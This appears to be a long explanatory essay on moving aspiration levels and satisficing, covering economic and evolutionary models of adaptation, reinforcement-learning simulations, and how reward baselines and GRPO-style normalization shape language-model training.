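Here n is the number of times the agent has chosen the option, so an untried option has a score of 0. On ordinary days the aspiration level moves part of the way towards the best average so far. On ambitious days it jumps to a fixed amount above that average. Ambitious days must keep occurring indefinitely, but they must become so rare that their share of all days approaches zero. For example, they could fall on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 10 of the first 100 days but only 100 of the first 10,000.

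Whatever the initial aspiration level, the share of days on which the agent chooses the best option then approaches 100 per cent, with probability 1. (If several options tie for best, this is their combined share.)

The proof depends on the case where the aspiration level exceeds every option's average. Every option the agent has tried then has a negative score, and each further disappointment lowers an option's score, so the agent turns to the others. This keeps happening, so the agent tries every option repeatedly and each option's average approaches its true value.

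The aspiration level stays close to the best average most of the time. Suppose the coffee seller knows all four sites and her aspiration stays at 160. The best site falls short by 10 a day, and the others by 30, 60 and 80. To keep the scores level, she visits each site in inverse proportion to its shortfall, so she spends 62 per cent of her days at the best one. With an aspiration of 151, she would spend 92 per cent of her days there, and with 150.1, 99 per cent. Her share of days there rises because, as her aspiration sinks towards 150, the best site's shortfall approaches zero while the others still fall short by at least 20. The ambitious days disturb this pattern, but they are too rare to change the long-run share.

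An agent needs to be both realistic and ambitious, because a realistic agent that is never ambitious can stay with a poor option forever. Ambition without realism makes every option seem about equally bad. If the coffee seller insisted on 10,000 a day, she would spend roughly a quarter of her time at each site and average about 115 a day.

A very high initial aspiration can replace the ambitious days if it falls slowly enough for the agent to try every option several times. But how high it must be depends on payoffs the agent doesn't know, and even then success is very likely, not certain. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that it is "more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations."

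Multiplying by n penalises a disappointing option for having been chosen often. Gilboa and Schmeidler compare this to someone who can tell a guest which restaurant is the best in town and still eat elsewhere because she went to that one yesterday. The multiplication is also useful because an agent that compared only averages might never return to a good option that happened to give poor results the first few times.

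The theorem describes the long run but doesn't limit how long the agent takes to get there. It also assumes that the options stay the same, so it would no longer apply to the coffee seller if customers at the best site got tired of her coffee.

### Learners that keep leaving the best option

Moving aspirations don't always lead to the best choice. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) studied a learner that chooses by chance. The learner becomes more likely to repeat a choice if the payoff exceeds its aspiration level, and less likely if the payoff falls short. The aspiration level then moves towards the payoff.

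They found that the adjustment can help, because a learner with a fixed, unrealistic standard may be dissatisfied with even the best option. But in a large class of problems, the learner never settles on that option and instead tends towards probability matching, which *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* defines as choosing each action as often as it is the best choice. Psychologists and experimental economists have repeatedly observed this in people.

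Suppose the coffee seller can park by the river or at the station. The crowd is by the river on 70 per cent of days and at the station on the rest. She earns 1 if she finds the crowd and 0 if she doesn't. Her best choice is to park by the river every day, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If she matched probabilities, parking by the river on a random 70 per cent of days and at the station on the rest, she would succeed on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of days.

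A simple version of the learning rule shows how she might end up there. Let p be the probability of the choice she has just made, a her aspiration level, and s a small number that sets how fast she learns:

after a success, p rises by s(1 − a)(1 − p)

after a failure, p falls by s × a × p

Her aspiration follows her average earnings, so it lies between 0 and 1, and every day without a crowd disappoints her. Even if she parked by the river every day, three days in ten would disappoint her and make her less likely to return. Her tendencies to return to the river and to leave it balance when she parks there about 68 per cent of the time, and she then succeeds on about 57 per cent of days.

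The problem arises because even the best option sometimes yields less than she has come to expect. If the river yielded the same amount every day, her aspiration would settle at that amount and she would have no reason to leave. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent is less affected by bad luck because it judges an option by its average result over all past tries, and one bad day hardly changes an average over hundreds of days.

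DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, attribute the difference to how the agents choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent always takes the option with the highest score, while Börgers and Sarin's learner chooses at random with shifting probabilities. DellaVigna and LiCalzi's agent knows the odds from the start and picks the option most likely to meet its target, the average of its past payoffs.

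Suppose one site brings in 110 on average and typically varies by 10, another brings in 120 but varies by 40, and the takings at both follow a bell curve. With a target of 100, the agent prefers the steady site, which meets the target 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the variable one. But parking there raises the agent's average takings, and with them its target, towards 110. At a target of 110, the steady site succeeds only half the time and the variable one 60 per cent of the time, so the agent switches to the variable site, which has the higher average. The switch requires no extra ambition, because the agent's success at the steady site raised the target.

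DellaVigna and LiCalzi's result requires symmetric payoffs, which are as likely to be any given amount above the average as below it. Without symmetry, the agent can keep choosing the option with the lower average. For example, one site might always bring in 100, while another brings in 90 on nine days out of ten and 1,000 on the tenth. The second averages 181, but an agent with a target of 100 will always choose the first, and its target will stay at 100.

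### Satisficing that turns into maximizing

Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent checks only whether its options are good enough, not which is best, and occasionally raises its standard slightly. Yet in the long run it chooses almost exactly like a maximizer who knew the payoffs from the start. Selten's manager also ends at a point where she can't improve any goal without lowering another. So we can't predict much about how far a satisficer will push unless we also know how its standard changes.

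An AI agent can have a standard that moves without rising after each success. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, extended an earlier method that ranks actions by the same product as Gilboa and Schmeidler's score, leaving aside a constant. The designer sets one overall target, and the agent's aspiration level in each situation is:

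aspiration = β × target + (1 − β) × value of the best known action

β is the fraction by which the agent's recent results fall short of the target. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, with a target of 195. An agent that averages 97.5 steps has a β of 0.5, so its aspiration lies halfway between the target and the best it thinks it can do, and it keeps exploring. Once it averages 195, β is 0 and it mostly repeats what works. The method did at least as well as standard ones on this task and on a small navigation task. Because the target stays at 195, reaching it ends the search. If the designer instead raised the target after every success, on a task without a maximum score, the agent would keep searching.

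### When the agent can create new options

The convergence theorem works because the coffee seller has four sites and the best brings in 150. People don't always accept the options they are given. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which some choices could bring either a large profit or ruin, and found that they were extremely reluctant to stick to the choices he offered and tried to invent safer ones.

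Gilboa and Schmeidler's guarantee fails when there are infinitely many options. An untried option scores 0, which is better than any option that has disappointed the agent, so an agent with a high aspiration level keeps trying new ones indefinitely. Gilboa and Schmeidler expect the guarantee to hold again if similar options have similar results. A shopkeeper who has charged $20 for something has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01, so she doesn't need to try every price. This similarity helps an agent search a large set, but the set still has to contain a best option.

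Suppose now that whenever the coffee seller is dissatisfied, she can create a site that brings in 10 per cent more than her best one so far. She starts at the site that brings in 100, with an aspiration level of 100 or less.

| How her aspiration moves | Four fixed sites | She can always create a better site |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks her past takings | Stays at 100 a day | Stays at 100 a day |
| 10 per cent above her last takings | Keeps moving between sites | Takings rise without limit |
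| Up after success, down after failure | Aspiration hovers around 150 | Takings rise without limit |
| Realistic, with rare ambitious days | Settles on 150 a day | Takings rise without limit, at longer and longer intervals |

The results of the last two rules change the most. Lowering her standards after failure no longer restrains her, because she never fails. With four sites, rare ambition did her little harm, since it sent her to worse sites for only a few days and led her to the best one. Now each ambitious day leads to a new site. If such a day raises her aspiration by 5, she creates one site each time, and her takings reach 259 after ten ambitious days and about 1.4 million after a hundred. If the ambitious days fall on days 1, 4, 9 and so on, the hundredth comes on day 10,000, and she has been content with what she has on nearly all the days up to then.

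Most inventions don't keep improving things by 10 per cent. If the first new site added 10 to her takings, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, her takings could never exceed 120. The limit would then come from what she can create, not from her standards.

Simon suggested measuring the difficulty of a search partly by how much effort it takes to learn more about the options. If each new site took her twice as much work as the last, a standard that fell as the search got harder would stop rising well before she reached the most she could earn. A standard that responded only to success and failure would keep rising as long as she succeeded, even if the work took up all her time.

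People whose aspirations stay close to what they can achieve may be raising their standards when they succeed and lowering them when they fail, and most people fail often. An agent that followed the same rule but rarely failed would keep raising its standards. The rule would restrain it least when it was most capable, which makes the human pattern less reassuring about such an agent.

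## Why evolution might favour standards that keep moving

Standards that rise with success take away much of the pleasure of what people gain, so it isn't obvious why natural selection would have left people with them. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest two benefits. Adaptation cuts short strong feelings, such as fear, that can contribute to ulcers, circulatory disease and infections if they persist. It also makes people more sensitive to the next change, as with the prisoner who comes to care about two extra feet of space. Economists have built models of the second benefit, and computer simulations suggest a third, faster learning.

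The economists' models assume that natural selection gives people wants, and people work out how to satisfy them. According to Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, natural selection can build in a taste for a balanced diet, whose benefits one person could hardly discover for herself. It can't build in knowledge of which tree is best this year, because local conditions change too fast. A desire for children alone would not be enough, because nobody has enough children to learn which way of living produces more. Suppose one way of living produces two children with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, and another produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. Someone who tried each once and kept the one with the better result, guessing if they tied, would choose the worse way a third of the time.

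### Happiness as a gauge with a short scale

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) treats happiness as a measuring device for comparing actions. It likens evolution to an employer who sets a worker's bonus but can't tell her how to do the job.

The worker is a forager who sees where the trees and dangers are and picks an action. Her output y, the fruit she brings home, is the action's average yield plus luck. Output gives her happiness V(y), and she looks for the action with the highest expected happiness. V must lie between 0 and 1, because a finite brain can produce only so much feeling. She also can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by a small amount ε or less, so she picks at random among those that seem as good as the best. Evolution selects the V that leads to the most fruit.

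Either limit alone would be harmless. If she could detect any difference in happiness, however small, any V that rises with output would lead her to the best action. If happiness had no ceiling, a steep enough V would make any difference noticeable. With both limits, V can be steep only over a short range, so it should be steep where that helps her tell the best action from nearly best ones. Rayo and Becker prove that the ideal V is a single step, with happiness at 1 if output reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. As ε shrinks, the threshold approaches the average output of the best action.

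Suppose the best tree yields 10 kilos a day on average and the next best 9, that daily yields at both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2, and that ε is 0.1. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 kilos, average happiness at the two trees would differ by only 0.05, which is less than ε, so she couldn't tell which was better. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 10 kilos, she would be happy on 50 per cent of days at the best tree and 31 per cent at the other. That difference of 0.19 is more than ε, so she could tell.

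Then the rains come, and the trees yield 30 and 29. If the threshold stayed at 10, she would be happy every day at either tree and could no longer tell them apart. If it moves to 30, the difference between her chances of being happy at each tree is 0.19 again. She now gathers three times as much fruit but is still happy half the time.

A step caps her happiness without capping her pursuit. Fruit beyond the threshold adds nothing to her happiness, but she still prefers whichever action is most likely to reach the threshold, like the agent that keeps refilling its cauldron. In this model, that is always the action with the highest average yield, because luck varies by the same amount whatever she does.

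The step also depends on strong feelings being harmless within the limits. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker suppose instead that happiness far from a neutral level harms the body, and that the harm grows with the square of the distance. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the limits on happiness don't bind, the best V is a straight line, with happiness, measured from neutral, equal to output minus the standard. This is the simplest model of satisfaction, S = x − a, here derived from a biological argument.

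### Habits and neighbours

The ideal standard equals the output the forager can expect if she does her best, so it uses any information that helps to predict that output. If today's conditions are yesterday's plus a random change, the best predictor is yesterday's output. If changes partly wear off, the standard combines past outputs with a fixed amount. Because the standard already accounts for everything predictable, only luck makes her happy or unhappy, and the feeling never lasts long.

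Her neighbours' output is informative too, since drought affects everyone. If the others came home with 4 kilos, 5 is a good result. When conditions have both a shared part and a personal part that drifts, Rayo and Becker get:

standard = her last output + neighbours' average now − neighbours' average last time

Suppose a forager gathered 10 kilos last week, when her neighbours averaged 8. This week they average 12, so her standard is 14, her own 10 plus their increase of 4, and she is disappointed with 13. If everyone gathers the same amounts next week, her standard will be 13 and she will be content.

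She therefore gets used to her neighbours' success as well as her own. In Baucells and Sarin's model, someone used to 6 units whose peers consume 10 stays 2 units below her standard forever. In the model discussed here, her standard is 6 + 10 − 10 = 6, so she feels neutral. Researchers could test the two models by comparing people who have always had rich neighbours with people whose neighbours have recently become rich.

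A forager who understood that today's output raises tomorrow's standard might hold back today. Rayo and Becker show that holding back makes her better off only if the weights her standard gives to past outputs, discounted for delay, add up to more than 1. If her standard is yesterday's output and she cares slightly less about tomorrow than today, she still does her best. The model makes this result easier to reach by assuming that effort itself is no burden to her.

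*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that natural selection would favour people who don't foresee how their feelings will adjust. Suppose a first choice, such as moving to California, affects which later choices are best. A person's feelings should adjust after the move to help her choose well there, but foreseeing the adjustment could distort her decision about moving. In a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, students in Michigan expected Californian students to be much happier, but the two groups reported similar satisfaction. Diener and colleagues blamed such mistakes for continued striving. On Robson and Samuelson's account, these mistakes helped people's ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they made those ancestors happier.

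### Where the marks on the scale should go

Arthur Robson had proposed a different kind of imprecision in 2001. His decision maker compares two options with random values between 0 and 1, using a gauge that has only a few marks. She sees which marks each value lies between. If both fall in the same gap, she guesses, and is wrong half the time. She makes the fewest mistakes when a value is equally likely to fall in every gap, and with N marks her error rate is then:

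error rate = 1 / (2(N + 1))

One mark at the median gives 25 per cent, and nine marks give 5 per cent.

When the usual outcomes change, the marks should move. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2023), in *Adaptive utility*, propose a simple rule: each new outcome moves the two marks on either side of it a small step closer together. Marks therefore gather where outcomes are common, even though the rule uses no information about the odds. Larger steps adjust the marks faster but place them less precisely.

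In one of their simulations, all values are equally likely at first, and nine marks sit at 0.1, 0.2 and so on. High values then become much more common (the chance of a value below x changes from x to x⁵). If the marks stayed where they were, the error rate would rise from 5 to almost 14 per cent, because most values would fall into the top few gaps between marks. Average satisfaction, defined as the share of marks that an outcome exceeds, would rise from 0.50 to 0.87. As the marks move up, the error rate returns to about 5 per cent and average satisfaction to about 0.50. A value of 0.5, which used to be ordinary, is now among the worst.

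While outcomes keep improving, the marks lag behind and satisfaction stays above 0.50. A person with such a gauge has a reason to want a rising income, not just a high one, much like the woman trying to keep the pleasure of her first raise. Robson and Robalino think this may help explain why long-distance bus drivers' pay rises with their years at a firm, even though experience probably does little to improve their driving.

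Robson's rule counts mistakes without regard to their size. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, also considers the loss from each mistake. Where outcomes are rare, the marks are far apart, so two options in the same gap can differ a lot and a wrong guess can lose more. The best arrangement therefore puts more marks in those regions than Robson's rule does. Where outcomes are eight times as common, Robson's rule places eight times as many marks, while Netzer's places four times as many. Robson and colleagues find that with an adjustment rule close to Netzer's arrangement, satisfaction may return only part of the way after a change, or overshoot, but doubling every outcome still has no lasting effect on average satisfaction.

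### Objections to evolution as a designer

Natural selection has no aims, so Robson and Samuelson use the language of design only as shorthand for a process in which people with different feelings leave different numbers of descendants, until the most successful type dominates. This requires the right variants to arise. Rayo and Becker grant that selection can get stuck at a local optimum, a design better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall, although their model has only one. Robson and colleagues rely on what biologists call the phenotypic gambit, assuming that the most successful trait won and leaving out the genetics.

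*Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) challenges the close connection that some scholars see between an organism's fitness and a person's utility. One case it considers is adaptive preferences. Someone who comes to want what she already has is more satisfied, but doesn't have more children as a result.

The economists built their models to explain a pattern they already knew about, and other assumptions might explain it equally well. Robson and Samuelson cite some independent evidence for a limit on happiness, from studies in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fired faster under stronger electrical stimulation, but only up to a point. The evidence on people's lives fits less well, because a standard that soon catches up completely with a person's circumstances can't explain the lasting effects of large lottery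 wins or of disability. Rayo and Becker could reply that a standard should rise after a gain only to the extent that such gains usually lasted for our ancestors. But nobody knows how long those gains lasted, so that reply would let the model fit almost any amount of adaptation.

### Agents that learn faster when dissatisfied

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, found a benefit that doesn't depend on a limited gauge. They simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and separated the objective reward, which measures success at the task, from the subjective reward, from which the agent learns. The subjective reward has three parts:

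f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward for the latest step. Q is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow from an action, with rewards discounted by 1 per cent for each step of delay. The second part therefore compares the reward with an expectation, but unlike the prediction errors that dopamine neurons seem to track, it leaves out the reward still to come. The third part compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the weights, along with many aspiration levels, and kept the agents that collected the most objective reward. They treat f as a rough stand-in for happiness.

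The agents lived on a grid of squares with walls. One square held food, worth +1 for every step spent there, and a few held poison, worth −1. All other squares were worth 0, including a few traps that were hard to leave. In the simplest world, a 7-by-7 grid, an agent that found the food could stay there for the rest of its 2,500 steps.

Dubey and colleagues made this harder in three ways. In the second world, each meal sent the agent to a random square, so it had to learn the way to the food from every square. In the third, the agent could stay with the food, but the food moved every 1,250 steps. The fourth was like the second, but on a 13 by 13 grid, with food about twice as far away. The scores below are average totals of objective reward, and they are comparable only within a row because lifetimes differed.

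| World | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal moves the agent | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, each meal moves the agent | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

The comparison agent does well because its aspiration makes familiar squares unattractive. All its estimates start at 0. With an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square gives it −0.9, which lowers its estimate for that square below 0. Unvisited squares stay at 0, so the agent heads for squares it hasn't tried. The standard agent gets 0 from an empty square, learns nothing from it, and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

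An agent copes better when the food moves if it has not valued the old location too highly. In a smaller test world, the estimate for the food square settles at 100 for the standard agent and at 5 for a comparison agent with an aspiration of 0.95. When the food disappears, the prediction error is −1 for both, but the standard agent's estimate has much further to fall before other squares look better. Adding the expectation term lowers the comparison agent's settled estimate to 1.04.

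### What the expectation term does

The learning rule shows why that estimate is so low. After each step, the agent changes its estimate by:

α(f + γQ′ − Q)

The learning rate is α, Q′ is the best estimate available from the next square, and γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these simulations. Once learning settles, the bracket averages zero. Substituting the formula for f and solving for Q gives:

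Q = [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ] / (1 + w₂) + [γ / (1 + w₂)] × Q′

Dividing the first part by 1 + w₂ rescales every reward equally, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. But in the second part, the expectation term also divides the discount factor by 1 + w₂, which makes the agent more short-sighted. The best agent for the world where food moves has a w₂ of 0.1, which lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.90. A w₂ of 1 would lower it to 0.495.

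Suppose such an agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81, so the agent waits. At 0.90, it is worth 0.70, so the agent takes the smaller reward. Short-sightedness did little harm on the grids because there was only one kind of food, and the shortest route to it was still the best. Where larger rewards are further away, the expectation term would limit pursuit by reducing how far ahead the agent looks, not by making it content.

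### When a fixed aspiration matters

Subtracting a constant from every reward has no such lasting effect if the task never ends. With a comparison weight of 1, no expectation term and an aspiration of 0.9, every settled estimate is 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90 lower than without the aspiration. Because all the estimates fall by the same amount, their order doesn't change, and neither does the agent's final behaviour.

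The aspiration matters while the agent is still learning, because estimates that start at 0 are then far too high. A standard agent whose estimates all started at 90 would explore in exactly the same way. (Dubey and colleagues report that comparison can't be reduced to high starting estimates, but under their printed rule the two are equivalent if the starting estimates are high enough and the task never restarts.)

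Even a fixed aspiration can change the behaviour an agent settles on if the agent can end the task. Suppose it can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.5 per step, or leave through a door, which ends the task with no further reward. It would stay if it had no aspiration, but subtracting an aspiration of 0.9 makes each step there worth −0.4, so it leaves.

A moving aspiration can also have a lasting effect. Dubey and colleagues gave agents ten options whose average payoffs drifted at random for 5,000 steps. The best strategy they found was to start the aspiration at 1.5 and raise it by 0.005 every step. The agent had judged options it hadn't tried lately against an older, lower aspiration. They came to look better than its current choice, so it tried them again. It collected 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for the standard agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration. Its aspiration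 kept moving further out of reach, and by the end it was 26.5, while the best of the ten options paid about 11 on average.

### Too much aspiration, or too little difference

On the larger grid, the comparison agent sometimes came to avoid food. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a version without poison or traps, where each meal sent the agent back to its starting square. The agent had passed through that square so often that its estimate of the square's value had fallen well below zero, so it delayed eating. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one.

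The expectation term reduces this problem, because an agent that expects a bad result and gets 0 receives a positive subjective reward. Cutting the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through also helped, raising the score from 132 to 145. The aversion should eventually pass, since a fixed aspiration doesn't change the final order of the estimates. In a four-square test with an aspiration three times the best level, the agent was back on the shortest route by step 100. On a large grid, though, the agent's lifetime may end before the aversion passes.

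An aspiration that is too low causes the opposite failure. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a subjective reward of +0.1 from every empty square. Its total subjective reward is therefore high, but it has little reason to leave and will probably never find the food.

Dissatisfaction brings no benefit when ten options are similar. When the best option paid 1 on average and the others between −1 and 0.9, an agent with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 collected 4,649, compared with 4,384 for the standard agent. When the others all paid between 0.87 and 0.97, the two agents collected almost the same amount, 4,786 and 4,792, but the first fell short of its aspiration by an average of about 2.5 per step.

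In the first of these tests, an algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option and tries the uncertain ones scored 4,876, ahead of every agent with an aspiration. Dissatisfaction is therefore a simple way to make a learner explore, but it isn't the only way, or the best one when the options stay the same.

### Getting more of the same thing

In the economists' models and in these simulations, dissatisfaction helps agents get more of something else, whether fruit, offspring or objective reward. Dubey and colleagues found that the agents with the highest scores tended to be moderately unhappy. Nothing in the models makes an agent want less of the underlying goal. If adaptation did evolve for these reasons, its main effect would probably not be to restrain pursuit, although people now live in very different conditions and its effects may have changed.

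The models assume, however, that more is always better. A grid agent never gets full, so food is worth +1 on its two-thousandth step at the food square, the same as on its first. The models also assume that striving does no harm. Moving only takes a grid agent time, and Rayo and Becker's forager never gets tired or injured.

Suppose fruit beyond 10 kilos rotted before the forager could eat it, and every hour of climbing carried some risk. The feelings that served her best would then make her stop at 10 kilos, even if she could easily pick more. Fullness and tiredness are feelings of this kind. Selection may have favoured fixed limits where having more soon became useless or dangerous, and moving standards where having more usually kept helping. If so, the fact that people stop eating when they are full is weak evidence that they will ever feel they have enough money.

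## What a moving baseline does when an AI system is trained

When a language model learns from reward, the training software usually compares the reward for each answer with a baseline, a reference value that typically rises as the model improves. An answer that counted as a success early on may therefore count as ordinary later. The baseline looks very much like an aspiration level. But because of the rule that turns rewards into learning, a rising baseline doesn't make the system content with what it has, and by itself it doesn't make the system seek more.

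### The policy gradient

Suppose a system can choose action A, which pays 10, or action B, which pays 12. One adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p of choosing B, which starts at 50 per cent. (A large language model has billions of such numbers, called weights.) The policy gradient, the method behind most training of this kind, repeats four steps:

1. The system picks an action at random, using its current probabilities.
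2. It receives the reward for that action.
3. The training software works out which change in θ would make the same action more likely.
4. It changes θ in that direction, by an amount proportional to the reward.

Leaving out a small constant that sets the pace of learning, the change is:

change in θ = reward × slope

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. In the usual set-up it is 1 − p after choosing B and −p after choosing A. At the start, choosing B changes θ by 12 × 0.5 = +6, and choosing A changes it by 10 × (−0.5) = −5. Because both rewards are positive, choosing either action makes it more likely to be chosen again, even the worse one. The change after choosing B is slightly larger, so the average change is +0.5 and the system slowly comes to favour B.

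Now subtract a baseline from every reward before the last step.

| Baseline | Change after choosing A | Change after choosing B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | +6 | +0.5 |
| 11 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 12 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1,000 | +495 | −494 | +0.5 |

The average is the same every time. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only as the other falls, and the slopes average zero. Multiplying them by a constant still gives an average of zero. For any number of actions, with b as the baseline and ∇ meaning the slope with respect to the weights:

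Σ p(a) × b × ∇log p(a) = b × Σ ∇p(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, apply this argument to any quantity that the action can't affect. The quantity may depend on the situation and on everything that has happened so far, so a baseline that follows past rewards qualifies.

The baseline does change how noisy the learning is. With a baseline of 11, both actions push θ the right way by the same amount. With a baseline of 0, the two actions push θ in opposite directions, and the system needs many tries before B's small lead shows.

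### The signal fades but the preference stays

If the baseline follows the average of recent rewards, it starts at 11 and climbs towards 12 as the system chooses B more often. Once the system always chooses B, reward minus baseline is zero and learning stops. The woman's satisfaction with her raise faded in the same way, because her baseline rose to match her new pay.

The system still picks B, because nothing has moved θ back. If it tries A again, the reward is 2 below the baseline and A becomes even less likely. If it tries a new action, C, with a reward of 13, the reward is 1 above the baseline and C becomes more likely. The baseline then rises to 13, B's reward is now below it, and the system switches to C. The system has preferred the higher reward throughout, even though the learning signal has faded twice.

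Finding C is the hard part, because a system that picks B 999 times in 1,000 rarely tries anything else. A baseline equal to its average reward doesn't push it to explore, but one well above that average might. In 2021, Wesley Chung and three colleagues showed that baselines can affect where a learner ends up, because each update depends on the action it happened to try, not on an average over all actions. A low baseline makes whatever the learner tries more likely, so an early run of A can lock it into A, whereas a very high baseline makes whatever it tries less likely, so it keeps trying other things, rather like the coffee seller on her ambitious days.

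Börgers and Sarin's learner also compared payoffs with a moving standard, yet it kept leaving the best option. When that learner is nearly sure of a choice, a success hardly changes the choice's probability, but a disappointment cuts it sharply. Under the policy gradient, both changes shrink by the same factor as the choice nears certainty. A high baseline lowers an action's probability when that action is chosen and raises it when others are chosen, and these effects cancel on average.

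### Critics and groups

In longer tasks, some situations are better than others, so a single average makes a poor baseline. Researchers instead use the advantage, which is the total reward the system can expect after taking an action minus what it can expect from that situation on average. A second network, the critic, learns to forecast that average. When its forecasts are exact, the prediction error at each step equals the advantage on average. Many AI systems therefore learn from the same kind of prediction error that dopamine neurons seem to track.

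A critic has to be about as large as the model it helps to train, which is expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a right answer to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that gets two of eight attempts right has a mean of 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above the mean. When the model gets six right, the difference is 0.25, and when it gets all eight right, the difference is zero. The advantage of a right answer still falls after dividing by the standard deviation, from 1.73 to 0.58 to zero. The baseline keeps up with the model's ability more closely than most people's aspirations keep up with their income.

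Strictly, the group mean does depend on the action, because it includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless, because comparing an answer with the mean of the whole group gives the same result as comparing it with the mean of the other answers, except for a constant factor. With rewards of 10 and 12, the better answer is 1 above the group mean and 2 above the other answer, so the factor in this case is one half.

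### Dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more than subtracting the mean. Suppose two answers earn rewards of 12.00 and 12.01. Subtracting the mean leaves −0.005 and +0.005, which would hardly affect a learner. But the standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing by it gives −1 and +1. Rewards of 10 and 12 also become −1 and +1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference remains.

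A model trained this way keeps learning even as its improvements get smaller. It resembles Rayo and Becker's forager, whose threshold moves with the rains so that she can always tell the best tree from the next best. Of all the moving standards in ordinary training, this one comes closest to driving pursuit further, although it acts only on answers the model has already produced.

If the 0.01 came from noise in the scoring, the system takes a full step in a random direction, towards an answer that is no better. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth and the noise in the scores stays the same, this minimum rises a hundredfold.

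In small groups, the division can change which option a learner comes to prefer. In the earlier example, one site always brings in 100, while the other usually brings in 90 but brings in 1,000 on one day in ten. If the learner compares one visit to each and keeps only the sign of the difference, the steady site comes out ahead nine times in ten, so the learner comes to choose it. Without the division, it would learn to prefer the variable site.

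This can't happen when answers are either right or wrong, because a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. In that case, the division changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick explain that without the division the learner raises its average success rate, p, but with it, and with large groups, the learner raises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), which is steepest near 0 and 1. An improvement from 98.5 to 99.5 per cent counts about five times as much as one from 49.5 to 50.5. This resembles, in a mild form, the behaviour of the agent that keeps refilling its cauldron to make success slightly more certain.

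In practice, such a learner runs out of failures to learn from. At a success rate of 99.9 per cent, all eight answers will be right in 99 groups out of 100. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that group. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44 per cent of groups of eight on a set of 215,608 maths problems. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards those groups and samples more, so the model keeps working on problems it sometimes gets wrong. Here the designers are raising the target by choosing harder work, which probably does more than the baseline to keep a model improving.

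Developers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still used GRPO to train specialist models but replaced the later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns from others.

On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division seems to matter little. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports average first-try scores on four competition benchmarks of 23.4 per cent with the division and 23.5 per cent without it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found only small differences, though its runs lasted just 80 steps and used a small model.

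When a model is trained on several rewards at once, dropping the division can do harm. In a *GDPO* (2026) experiment, a small model was trained to use software tools and to format its requests correctly. With the division, 76 per cent of its outputs had the right format, and without it none did. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the size of each step to the problem.

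*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) offers a compromise. It objects that GRPO gives the same scale to questions already at their targets and questions far from them, and divides instead by a running average of the spread over all questions. Questions far from their targets then get larger updates, as they would if effort increased with dissatisfaction. The change made no clear difference to the results.

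### Reward centring and PopArt

Reward centring subtracts the running average reward from every reward before the system estimates any values. Abhishek Naik, Yi Wan, Manan Tomar and Richard Sutton studied it in 2024 for tasks that never end. If a system receives a reward of 12 at every step and discounts the future by 1 per cent a step, the value of its situation is 12 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,200. A mistake that reduces one reward by 2 lowers this value to 1,198, and the system has to learn the large part the two values share before it can distinguish them. Subtracting the average reward of 12 changes the two values to 0 and −2.

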